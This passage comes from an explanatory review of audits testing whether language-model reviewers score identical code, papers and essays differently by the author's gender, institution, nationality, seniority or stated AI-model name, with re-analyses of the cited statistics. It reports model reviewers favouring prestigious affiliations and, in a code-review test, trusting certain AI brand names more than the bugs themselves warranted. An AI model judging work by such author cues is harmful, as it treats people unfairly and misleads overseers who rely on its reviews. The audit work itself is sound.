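Indirect bias would require the women's submissions to share some harmless style that the reviewers liked. Their code was slightly less complex than the men's and scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of maintainability (84.2 against 81.3), though neither difference was statistically significant. But the prompt asked about maintainability, so a reviewer that rewarded it was following the prompt. The participants also chose their own models. If women and men chose different ones, the reviewers may have preferred one model's code to another's.

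The small sample makes it hard to rule out a real difference in quality. Women's submissions passed their tests 38.5% of the time and men's 43.1%. The 95% uncertainty range for that difference runs from about 25 points in the men's favour to 15 in the women's. The test results are "similar" only in the sense that the difference between them is not statistically significant. The reviewers also had to judge readability, which the tests don't measure.

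The reviewers also could not easily judge correctness, because the prompt did not tell them what the code was supposed to do. They approved about two thirds of the code, while about two fifths of it passed the tests.

### Eleven reviews of the same submission

One table in the paper lists 58 submissions from women and 39 from men, but another lists the reverse. The first table probably has its columns swapped, because there were 429 reviews of women's code and 638 of men's, which is exactly 39 × 11 and 58 × 11. The pass rates also fit the second table, as 15 of 39 is 38.5% and 25 of 58 is 43.1%.

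This doesn't affect the approval rates, but another discrepancy is harder to explain. If 26.5% of the 59 participants were women, about 16 women took part. With two tasks each, they could have made at most 32 submissions, not 39.

The bigger problem is the significance test. Janzen and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.008, meaning a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. But their test treats the 1,067 reviews as independent, as though each concerned a different person's code. Several reviewers will reject a function with an obvious bug, and the test counts an unusually good or bad submission eleven times.

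The usual correction depends on *r*, the correlation between two reviews of the same submission. With *m* reviews of each submission, the variance of the average approval rate grows by a factor of

*1 + (m − 1)r = 1 + 10r.*

The eleven reviews are as informative as reviews of eleven different submissions if *r* is 0, but only as informative as one review if *r* is 1, because the reviewers then always agree.

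The paper doesn't make this correction, so the figures that follow are a new calculation from its published numbers. Before rounding, the gap is 7.8 percentage points, with a simple standard error of about 3.0. Dividing one by the other gives a *z* of about 2.6, and by convention a result is significant if *z* is above 1.96. The corrected value is

*z = 2.63 / √(1 + 10r).*

| Correlation *r* | Variance multiplied by | Corrected *z* | p-value |
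| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.63 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.52 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1.18 | 0.24 |

The result is no longer significant if *r* exceeds about 0.08, a very low correlation. Two reviewers who each approved two thirds of submissions at random would agree on 55% of them, and at *r* = 0.08 they would agree on 59%. Janzen and colleagues don't report how often their reviewers agreed, but models that respond to the code at all should agree more often than that. Most participants also seem to have contributed more than one submission, which further reduces the independent evidence.

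Of the four gaps, the 16-point gap for the LLaMA models is the largest and the only one that was significant on its own, with a p-value of 0.04. But testing several gaps makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, and a common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

The data give no sign that these reviewers were harsher on women's code, but do not show that the gap is zero. If *r* is 0.2, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for men to an 18-point advantage for women.

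### Prompts and reviewers called Jack and Sarah

A third study by Janzen and colleagues used no human participants. Models wrote code for five small tasks, such as converting Roman numerals, from prompts worded in a stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral way. Some prompts also introduced the user as Jack or Sarah, a computer science undergraduate. The code passed its tests 54% to 57% of the time, whatever the wording.

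The female-coded prompts led to longer code that scored higher for maintainability. But these prompts also asked for brief comments and used words such as "readable" and "well-documented", while the male-coded prompts asked for code only and used words such as "optimized" and "robust". The models may just have written what each prompt asked for.

Other models then reviewed this code while playing a male reviewer (Jack), a female reviewer (Sarah) or a neutral one. OpenAI's models and the LLaMA models tended to be stricter as Sarah than as Jack, while Anthropic's gave the same verdicts in every role. The roles differ in more than the name, since Jack is "efficiency-focused" and Sarah "maintainability-focused". As Jack, the models approved code from female-coded prompts slightly more often than code from male-coded ones (p = 0.049). There was no significant difference in the other two roles.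 Even a much clearer difference would not be evidence of direct bias, because the two kinds of prompt produced different code.

Testing for direct bias would have taken little more work. The researchers had 97 finished submissions, eleven reviewers and two names, so they could have had every reviewer judge each submission twice, once with Jack as its author and once with Sarah.

### Choosing developers from their profiles

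Models sometimes respond to personal details when choosing between people. In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) divided 1,000 real GitHub profiles into 100 groups of ten, with two people each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India and Nigeria. They asked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as recruiters, pick six people from each group for a software team and give each person chosen one of 56 tasks. Each model did this ten times for every group, for a total of 3,000 team selections.

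The researchers then estimated how country and pronouns affected a person's chance of being selected, after adjusting for other features of the profile, such as its length and any mention of degrees, experience or particular technologies. They report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection. Someone with a 60% chance of selection has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.79 would reduce that person's chance to 54%, and one of 1.46 would raise it to 69%.

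| Profile | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| she/her | 0.79 | 1.10 (n.s.) | 1.05 (n.s.) |
| they/them | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Brazil | 1.02 (n.s.) | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| India | 1.06 (n.s.) | 1.52 | 1.05 (n.s.) |
| Nigeria | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.39 |

The baseline is people who use he/him in the pronoun rows and Americans in the country rows. "N.s." means not statistically significant.

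These numbers don't match the paper's introduction, where Parziale and colleagues write that people from Nigeria and people who use she/her were less likely to be selected. In the results, all three models preferred Nigerians to otherwise similar Americans, and only GPT-4o-mini selected she/her users less often.

Their conclusion that the models steered she/her users towards clerical and supportive work has a similar problem. The study measures how often people got each type of task relative to coding, and DeepSeek Chat's ratios for she/her users were 0.14 for clerical tasks and 0.16 for supportive ones. A ratio below 1 means that she/her users were less likely than he/him users to get that work instead of coding. All three models also gave she/her users fewer organisational tasks relative to coding, which fits the paper's claim about leadership roles better.

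The analysis also repeats the mistake of counting the same evidence several times. Each model chose from the same ten profiles ten times, and the regression treats those choices as independent. The correlation between repeats, *r*, multiplies the variance by 1 + 9*r*, and *r* is probably high because the same model is answering the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini's result for she/her users would lose significance if *r* exceeded about 0.5, and its result for Nigeria would do so if *r* exceeded about 0.6. The penalty for they/them would remain significant even if every repeat had given the same answer.

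That penalty is therefore the study's strongest finding. With an odds ratio of 0.03, a 60% chance of selection falls to about 4%. Judging by the wide margins of error, though, the finding probably rests on a few dozen people. The researchers compared different people's real profiles rather than changing only the pronouns on one profile, so other differences in the descriptions could have contributed. In an earlier experiment by Nakano and colleagues, which Parziale and colleagues cite, changing only the location on a profile could change whom ChatGPT recruited.

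### Why choosing people differs from judging their code

A recruiter has to use the little information in a short profile to guess how well someone will work, but a code reviewer can examine the work itself. If a function mishandles an empty list, the reviewer can find the bug by reading the code, and knowing the author's pronouns doesn't help. The author's details may still influence a reviewer who is unsure, but the code is much better evidence.

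The team experiment also required the models to reject four of ten people. When the profiles are similar, even a slight preference can affect who is rejected. A code reviewer has no such quota and can approve all ten pull requests, so the odds ratios above can't be used as estimates of bias in code review.

The direction of a bias can change from one task to another. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* describes a test in which 22 models chose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The researchers then swapped the names and asked again, so that differences between the CVs cancelled out. Every model favoured the female names overall, across 70 professions. GPT-4o-mini appeared to have the opposite preference in the team experiment. If two ways of choosing people can give opposite results, neither reliably predicts how gender will affect a model's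 reviews of code.

### Names, countries and job titles on identical code

As of December 2026, no published paired audit appears to have had model reviewers judge identical code under different human names, countries or job titles. There is therefore no direct test of whether models are harsher on code from women, junior engineers or people in particular countries, or whether they treat all authors alike.

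The best experiment of this kind on seniority used human reviewers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. The job title shown for each piece's author was chosen at random for each reviewer, and was either the company's most junior engineering level or "Principal", which is several levels higher.

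The engineers rated the code lower when its author had the junior title. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations of a single rating, on a scale combining quality, readability and security. They also considered the junior authors less competent. This effect did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers. The title made no detectable difference to how many comments they left, and the study did not ask them to approve or reject the code, so it isn't clear that the lower ratings would have delayed anyone's work.

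Models may have learned the same habit from human reviews, but that is speculation. The novice comments in the contest experiment don't settle the question, because they also warned that the code might fail, which a job title doesn't do. A title's effect would be easier to test on a model than on people, because a model can review the same code under both titles without remembering the first review.

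The closest test of nationality bias varied how the English was written. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 Python exercises, then reworded them with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded both versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar and style. Neither model graded the reworded programming answers significantly lower, but both gave lower grades to essays with such phrasing.

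The largest programming penalty that Jadhav and colleagues report for this phrasing is 0.15 points, from Qwen. With only 20 exercises, the 95% range is roughly −0.1 to 0.4 points, so a small penalty is still possible. All the answers were also correct, which leaves less room for doubt than a typical pull request does. A reviewer that ignores a surface cue such as unusual phrasing might still respond to a profile that names the author's country.

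Zhao and colleagues tested a "minority groups" note, the closest thing to a demographic label on code, but the results were inconclusive. Researchers have also put the names of AI models on code. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, the reviewers could afterwards identify who had submitted the code 99.8% of the time, so reviewers can notice a name in the metadata.

Models also seem to respond to personal details when they write code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B with 18 descriptions of the user that varied nationality, gender and experience. As many as 70% of the models' reasoning traces, the working they write out before answering, mentioned those details, although the details were irrelevant to the tasks. The quality of the code also varied with the description. If models respond to an author's profile in the same way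 when they review code, their verdicts could vary too, but that would have to be tested.

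## Experiments that change the author's name or institution on a text

Researchers have tested author cues much more thoroughly on research papers than on code. A paper normally has a name and an institution at the top, and an experimenter can replace both without changing the argument.

### From job applications to research papers

The method comes from studies of hiring. In a *résumé audit*, researchers send employers applications that differ in one cue, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies to each version. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) cites an audit by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who found that recruiters responded to some names more than to others.

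Language models allow a more precise version of this experiment. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, point out that an employer who got the same résumé twice would recognize the test, so hiring researchers have to write many different résumés, and the differences between them make the comparison less precise. A model doesn't remember earlier reviews, so it can review the same paper thousands of times under different names.

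A model may have seen a paper in training, which complicates these experiments. GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues had picked, because its training data included drafts and press coverage. The researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do this.

### Sixteen institutions on the same papers

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) used 252 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Nine models, all old by now, wrote a short review of each paper and rated it from 1 to 10. Each prompt named one author and one institution. Eight of the institutions rank highly, including MIT, Cambridge, TU Munich and Tsinghua, and eight rank lower, with two in the United States and one each in Germany, China, Vietnam, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. For each paper,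 every institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's. This gave 16 versions with a stronger institution and 16 with a weaker one, and therefore 256 comparisons between the two groups.

The table shows the results for the rejected papers, as percentages of comparisons. The last column is a new calculation of the average gap. It subtracts the second column from the first, which treats every difference as exactly one point. A few differences were two points, so the real gaps are probably a little larger.

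| Model | Stronger institution rated higher | Weaker institution rated higher | Tie | Approximate gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9 | 7.6 | 65.4 | 0.19 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9 | 9.7 | 68.4 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Small | 14.3 | 4.4 | 81.4 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6 | 6.9 | 77.4 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3 | 10.4 | 74.3 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8 | 1.8 | 92.4 | 0.04 |
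| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0 | 10.7 | 75.4 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0 | 0.9 | 95.1 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 2.8 | 92.3 | 0.02 |

All nine models favoured the stronger institutions, on both accepted and rejected papers, but the size of the effect varied about tenfold. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because all nine are comfortably significant on a test that seems to count each paper once, unlike the tests in several of the code studies.

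Nationality is a more serious worry, but the detailed win rates that Macharla Vasu and colleagues publish make it unlikely to be the main explanation. The names match the institution's country, and four of the eight weaker institutions are in Africa or Vietnam, while none of the stronger ones are, so a model that marked down African names would produce much the same table. However, in every model, each of the eight stronger institutions, including the two Chinese universities, Tsinghua and Peking, won more of its comparisons than any of the weaker ones did. In five of the nine models, the institution with the fewest wins was Savannah State University in the United States, whose invented authors were called Liam Smith and Olivia Johnson.

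The reviews sometimes mention the institution. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and gave the paper a 6, while the same paper attributed to Peking University got an 8. QwQ wrote that it didn't recognise Dong A University as a top institution, added that this shouldn't bias the review, and gave the paper a 6, compared with a 7 when the affiliation was MIT. In a few cases, QwQ appears to have made allowances for a lesser-known university and rated the paper higher.

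### Papers near the acceptance line

A gap of 0.19 points matters only if it moves a paper's rating across a threshold. To estimate how often that happens, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a pass mark for each of four models, based on that model's ratings of papers with no author listed, then counted how many verdicts changed when they added an institution.

With Gemini, adding a weaker institution turned 17.5% of acceptances into rejections, compared with 10.3% for a stronger one. Adding a weaker institution also turned 10.3% of rejections into acceptances, compared with 16.7% for a stronger one. The effect of prestige is the difference between weaker and stronger institutions, which was about 7 percentage points for accepted papers and 6 for rejected ones. For the other three models, it was between 2 and 6 points.

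Quoting only one figure from each pair would exaggerate the effect. Even when a stronger institution was added, a tenth of the papers Gemini had accepted fell below the acceptance threshold, so much of the movement comes from adding any author at all, or from ordinary instability near the threshold. The threshold is also odd, because ICLR accepted 31.7% of submissions but the researchers set it at the 31.7th percentile of ratings, which, read literally, accepts about two thirds of papers. A stricter threshold would put different papers at risk, so these rates can't be applied to the real conference.

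### Preferences that a whole-number score hides

Most comparisons in the table are ties, but a tie between two whole numbers can conceal a preference. Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the score with the highest probability the *hard rating*. Their *soft rating* is the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

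*soft rating = sum of (score × probability of that score).*

Suppose a model reviews the same paper twice and assigns these invented probabilities.

| Score | Probability with MIT | Probability with a little-known university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 55% | 65% |
| 7 | 40% | 20% |

The hard rating is 6 for both universities. The soft rating is 6.35 with MIT (5 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.55 + 7 × 0.40) and 6.05 with the other university.

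The hidden 0.3 points can affect real decisions, because many systems draw the score at random according to these probabilities instead of always giving the most likely one. If a paper needs a 7 to pass, it passes in 40% of runs when it lists MIT and in 20% when it lists the other university.

On accepted papers, Ministral 8B's hard ratings favoured the stronger institution in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 1.5%, with ties in the rest. Its soft ratings showed a preference far more often, favouring the stronger institution in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues take this as a sign that training has masked a stronger underlying bias.

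The figures don't quite support calling the preference "stronger" in soft ratings. A difference of 0.01 in soft rating counts as a win, so nearly all the ties disappear and both columns of wins grow. With ties excluded, the stronger institution won 74% of comparisons by hard rating and 72% by soft rating. On rejected papers, its share was slightly lower by soft rating than by hard rating for all seven models with soft ratings. The soft ratings do show that the preference affects most papers, not only the few where the printed score changed. Measuring its size would require the average difference in soft ratings, which a count of wins doesn't provide.

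The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. The paper reports no soft ratings for Gemini or GPT-4o-mini.

### Seniority and publication record

The largest effects in the same study came from cues about the author's career. Macharla Vasu and colleagues kept the name and institution the same but described the author as either a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or an undergraduate. In a separate test, they listed either 100 publications in top venues or none.

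When both authors were at a stronger institution, Gemini rated the senior researcher higher on 41% of accepted papers and the undergraduate higher on 5%. GPT-4o-mini preferred the author with 100 publications on 43% of those papers and never preferred the one with none. At a weaker institution, the 43% rose to 52%, so a long publication record seems to matter slightly more there. That pattern doesn't hold for every model. All nine models tended to favor the author with more publications, but Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B did so on only 6% to 14% of papers, well below the "at least 20–50%" that the paper's text reports for every model.

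Real co-workers rarely differ as much as an author with 0 top publications and one with 100. But these cues are closer to what a code reviewer might see than a university is. Microsoft's engineers rated identical code slightly lower when its author had a junior title, and the models in this experiment did something similar with papers.

### Harvard, Stanford and two less famous neighbours

Howell and colleagues separated prestige from nationality by using only American universities. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away. The ten papers came from *PNAS*, a leading journal, and covered fields from applied mathematics to political science.

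GPT-4o-mini assessed each paper in two roles. As an editor, it scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, it read recent abstracts from the field, gave its own score, wrote comments and recommended acceptance or rejection. Each of the five prompts produced 80,000 responses (40 names, four universities, ten papers and 50 repeats), plus 500 for papers with no author, for a total of 402,500 across all five prompts.

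Papers from the two less prestigious universities got scores about 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. Both differences are less than one point on a score of 85 out of 100. The reviewer recommended rejection slightly more often (7.2% compared with 6.7%), and the editor's rejection rate hardly changed.

Howell and colleagues apply the Holm correction for multiple tests because the study looks at dozens of subgroups. The editor's lower scores for less prestigious universities remain significant after the correction in the physical, biological and social sciences. The overall effect of prestige on rejections has a p-value of 0.045, and the effect is not significant within any single field. Other papers still cite the 2025 version as evidence of a higher risk of rejection, but in the August 2026 revision Howell and colleagues describe such effects as mostly fragile.

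The large number of responses gives a very precise estimate of GPT-4o-mini's behaviour on these ten papers, but ten papers are weak evidence about papers in general. All ten had already been published in a selective journal, so few were near rejection. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker submissions. This is plausible because, for most models in the ICLR experiment, the prestige effect was larger on rejected papers.

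The two experiments found surprisingly similar gaps for GPT-4o-mini. One was 0.09 points on a rating of around 7, or a little over 1%, and the other, in the editor's scores, was 1.0%.

An affiliation could be weak evidence of hidden errors, because a reviewer can't check whether the authors ran their experiments properly. Howell and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to give weight to Harvard, because the text was identical and the affiliation therefore carried no further information about it. But a reviewer with a single copy doesn't know about the others. Even so, an affiliation, like an author's history of bugs, would justify more checking and not a lower score.

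To look for the source of the preference, Howell and colleagues also asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. In these CVs, people at Harvard and Stanford had tenure far more often than people at the other two universities, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model also gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% in American national data. The reviews showed almost no gender gap despite the large one in the CVs. Since a model can reproduce a stereotype about careers without applying it to a paper, the CVs are weak evidence about why the reviews favour prestige.

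### Invented CVs and famous names

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested the effect of a full CV, which gives much more information about an author than a university name does. They had Llama 3 8B invent an impressive CV and a weak one for the first author of each of 500 abstracts in five fields. Four models then scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, with and without a CV. The researchers also credited each of another 1,000 abstracts to one of 100 famous scientists, 20 in each field.

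Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. One reason may be that many abstracts already had the top score on several criteria, so those scores could only fall. To get around this, Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring.

An abstract can land in the lowest tenth partly because the model happened to score it low with that exact prompt. Almost any change to the prompt, relevant or not, will then tend to raise the score, and high scores will tend to fall for the same reason. A third CV, neutral but equally long, would have shown how much of the change had nothing to do with the author's standing. The averages over all abstracts avoid this problem, and the effects there also vary by model. Impressive CVs did not significantly change the scores from Claude 3.5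 Sonnet and Mixtral, and weak CVs did not significantly change those from Llama 3 8B.

Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models are more easily swayed because they know more about scientists and universities. That could explain a reaction to famous names, but the credentials in an invented CV are in the prompt, where a small model can read them too. The ICLR experiment also doesn't fit this explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B was about as steady as the 8B version.

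### An audit that found no prestige effect

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from the other audits. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 submissions with no author listed, with authors at highly ranked institutions, or with authors at obscure ones. The average scores out of 10 were almost identical across the three conditions.

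| Model | No author | High prestige | Low prestige |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi also tested whether models check famous authors less carefully. He planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as an abstract that claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up where the results reported 2.25. With the ordinary prompt, the models caught 12.1% of them. Across the experiment, the chance of catching an error did not depend significantly on the author's institution. None of the other audits measured this, and it is arguably a more useful test than comparing scores, because a reviewer that gives everyone the same score can still miss more of some authors' mistakes.

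The design could have hidden a preference. The low-prestige institutions were fictitious, so the models had no reputation to react to, only a modest-sounding name. The models' scores also barely varied with the quality of the paper, which left little room for a preference between universities to show. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while both models, when they read only the text, gave every group of papers between 7.0 and 7.2.

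Alharbi's results are also closer to those of other studies than they seem. The gaps between high and low prestige are 0.06 and 0.05 points, or about 0.7% to 0.8% of the score. Howell and colleagues found gaps of 0.6% to 1.0% and called prestige the dominant cue. In the ICLR 2025 experiment, five of the nine models had gaps of 0.05 points or less. Alharbi's differences may be noise, but they are no smaller than effects that other researchers detected with more data and reported as bias.

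### Nationality and expected opinions

The biggest shifts in any of these experiments come from political texts. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten descriptions of the source, including no source, "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, and various AI models. The study, later published in *Science Advances*, collected 192,000 judgements.

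When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of writer and judge. When the source was "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's 4.5-point fall was not statistically significant.

The details suggest that the models penalised statements that didn't fit the author's stated nationality, rather than Chinese authors as such. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the statement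 was attributed to an American, because it didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement was slightly higher for Chinese sources and slightly lower for American ones, and on the environment there was no visible effect against Chinese sources.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models check whether a statement matches the views they associate with people from that country. This is still a failure of invariance, and it is unfair because it penalises people for disagreeing with their government. But the models were asked how much they agreed with a statement, not how well it was written. A function that adds up invoices doesn't contradict any national position, so these figures are weak evidence of how models would judge a Chinese engineer's code.

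### Essays in non-native English

An essay's wording can reveal where its author comes from, even without a name. Jadhav and colleagues reworded programming answers and essays to sound non-native. The two models' grades barely changed for the programming answers but fell by 1.35 and 0.90 points out of 10 for the essays. Informal language lowered essay grades more, by 1.90 and 1.20 points.

These effects are much larger than those of any university name. They are also harder to classify, because clear prose is part of what makes an essay good, and a teacher might fairly deduct marks for awkward phrasing. In this experiment the instructions told the models to ignore grammar and style, so the deduction was at least a failure to follow the marking rules. Phrasing is not part of what makes a programming answer good, and the same seems to be true of maths. *Nonstandard English and the Automated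 Scoring of…* used students' own maths answers and found that converting dialect features to standard English made no difference to GPT's scores, although changing the grading prompt did.

Researchers can also compare a model's grades on real essays with those of trained human raters, rather than rewording finished essays to imitate non-native English. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) that did this with 880 essays from an English proficiency test, 220 each by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The grader, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, was more lenient than the human raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards the German speakers.

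Being lenient towards everyone only makes the model a less severe grader. The extra leniency towards German speakers could be bias, since it helps one group more than the others. But this design assumes the human grades are fair. If the raters were a little hard on German speakers, a fair model would also appear more lenient towards them.

### Effects that recur and effects that change direction

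Markers of academic standing have the most consistent effect. Highly ranked institutions, senior positions and long publication lists raised scores in nearly every model whose scores changed at all, and weak CVs lowered scores. Changing only the institution usually shifts the score by around 1%. Nobody has yet published a comparable test on the newest models.

Gender effects depend on the model. For rejected papers from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated papers higher under men's names in 19.0% of comparisons and under women's names in 13.3%, while Mistral Small favored men's names in 5.3% and women's in 10.4%. Howell and colleagues found that women scored 0.2% lower than men with GPT-4o-mini's editor, and that Black authors scored 0.2% to 0.3% lower than white authors.

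One of their gender results remained significant after the Holm correction. The gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The ICLR experiment offers a rough check because it used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which slightly favoured women's names at both MIT and Gondar, and by at least as much at Gondar as at MIT. This doesn't refute the result, since the universities and papers were different, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on it.

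The direction of the effect can change from one document to the next, even within a single model. Popov asked three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to score the writing in four texts he had written, from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model scored each version 152 times.

On average, Claude and Gemini each scored texts 0.05 points lower under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", and GPT scored them the same. An audit that reported only these averages would have missed larger differences, in both directions, on individual texts. Gemini scored "Chen" 0.35 points lower on an extract from a book and 0.24 points higher on an answer to an economics exam question. Claude's differences ranged from −0.28 on a text about chess to +0.22 on the exam answer.

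The averages are also less certain than they seem. Popov's 95% range for Gemini's average, −0.085 to −0.022, reflects only the variation between repeated scores of the same four texts. If we treat those texts as a sample of all the texts someone might submit, the range widens to roughly −0.44 to +0.34, so the average could be negative or positive.

Model size or training may explain some reversals. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked models to play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, largely because they favoured poorer countries. Two small open models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North. Favouring the person with less access is defensible when a professor shares resources, but not when a reviewer judges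 work.

The researchers had first tried a simpler version of the experiment, with one request at a time and no limit on how many the professor could grant. Every model approved every request, whatever the country. Code review has no limit on approvals either, so a preference that appears when a model is forced to choose may never show up in a reviewer's approvals, except when the code is borderline.

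## Experiments that say an AI wrote the work

Coding agents now open pull requests themselves, and ICLR requires every paper submitted for its 2027 conference to include a section on how the authors used AI. The material given to a model reviewer may therefore show that an AI did some or all of the work, and sometimes which AI. Researchers test the effect of this information the same way they test the effect of authors' names and universities.

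### AI names on identical code

In September 2026, one researcher posted a test of this kind on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers publish. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 short Python programs, each in a clean version that passed its tests and a buggy version that differed only by one planted mistake. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, then reviewed the programs: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Each program had either a "submitted by" line with the name of an AI model or an invented name, or no such line.

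The reviewer had to choose between merging the program and testing it first. The prompt stated that a test takes 3 minutes and that a merged bug costs 2 hours, so merging is the cheaper choice only when

*risk of a bug × 120 minutes < 3 minutes,*

which means a risk below 2.5%. The researcher recorded the probability that the model gave to "merge", averaged over the clean and buggy versions. Like the soft ratings of research papers, this picks up shifts that are too small to change the verdict.

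When gpt-oss was the reviewer, naming any of the 12 model families as the author lowered the merge probability on average. The label "an external assistant", which has no reputation, caused the largest drop, 20 percentage points. Among real models, the drop was smallest for OpenAI names and largest for Gemma names, which changed 34 of 126 decisions from merge to test.

For Qwen, by contrast, every Claude name raised the merge probability more than any Qwen name did when the prompt was in English, and names from its own family ranked last. The researcher also translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese but left the code and the "submitted by" line unchanged. The table shows Qwen's merge probabilities in percent when no name was given, and how many percentage points a name added or removed.

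| | English | Polish | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean code, no name | 16 | 34 | 51 |
| Buggy code, no name | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| Change with an invented name | +7.7 | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| Change with "Claude Opus 4.6" | +18.9 | +3.1 | +8.0 |

In English, the name of a Claude model changed Qwen's verdict by 19 points, while an actual bug changed it by 7. Changing the language of the instructions reversed the effect of an invented name, from trust to mild suspicion. But Qwen's verdicts favored this Claude name over an invented one in all three languages tested, by 11 points in English, 5 in Polish and 11 in Chinese.

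### Why the names probably don't reflect skill

The three reviewers didn't agree about which model names to trust. If their trust reflected real knowledge of which models write better code, their rankings should have been roughly similar. The correlations between their rankings in English were +0.15, −0.14 and −0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and none was clearly different from zero. In the other conditions the researcher tried, the only clear correlations were negative. Each reviewer's own ranking was stable, so the disagreement isn't just noise.

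Qwen was more likely to merge code attributed to an invented name, even though such a name has no track record. Its 19-point rise came when the code was attributed to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in 2026, and the researcher notes that none of the reviewers' training data extends that far. Qwen must have been responding to the brand or to how such names sound.

This evidence is weaker for gpt-oss, which recognised only seven of the names that each of the other reviewers did. With so few names, the uncertainty range for its agreement with Gemma reaches +0.46, which would mean the two rankings were moderately similar. It is also possible that one of the three reviewers is right and the other two are wrong, but a team could find out which only by testing the models' code itself.

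The researcher spent about 16 and a half hours on the experiment, which was for an application to a research training programme. The results are based on 63 of the 100 programs, ten of which the researcher checked by hand, while an AI agent checked the rest. The experiment included no commercial models, and the reviewers ran with reasoning switched off. A reviewer that can work through the code should find more of the bugs and rely less on the stated author, so the effects may well be smaller in a commercial review tool.

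### "Your own" and "another model's"

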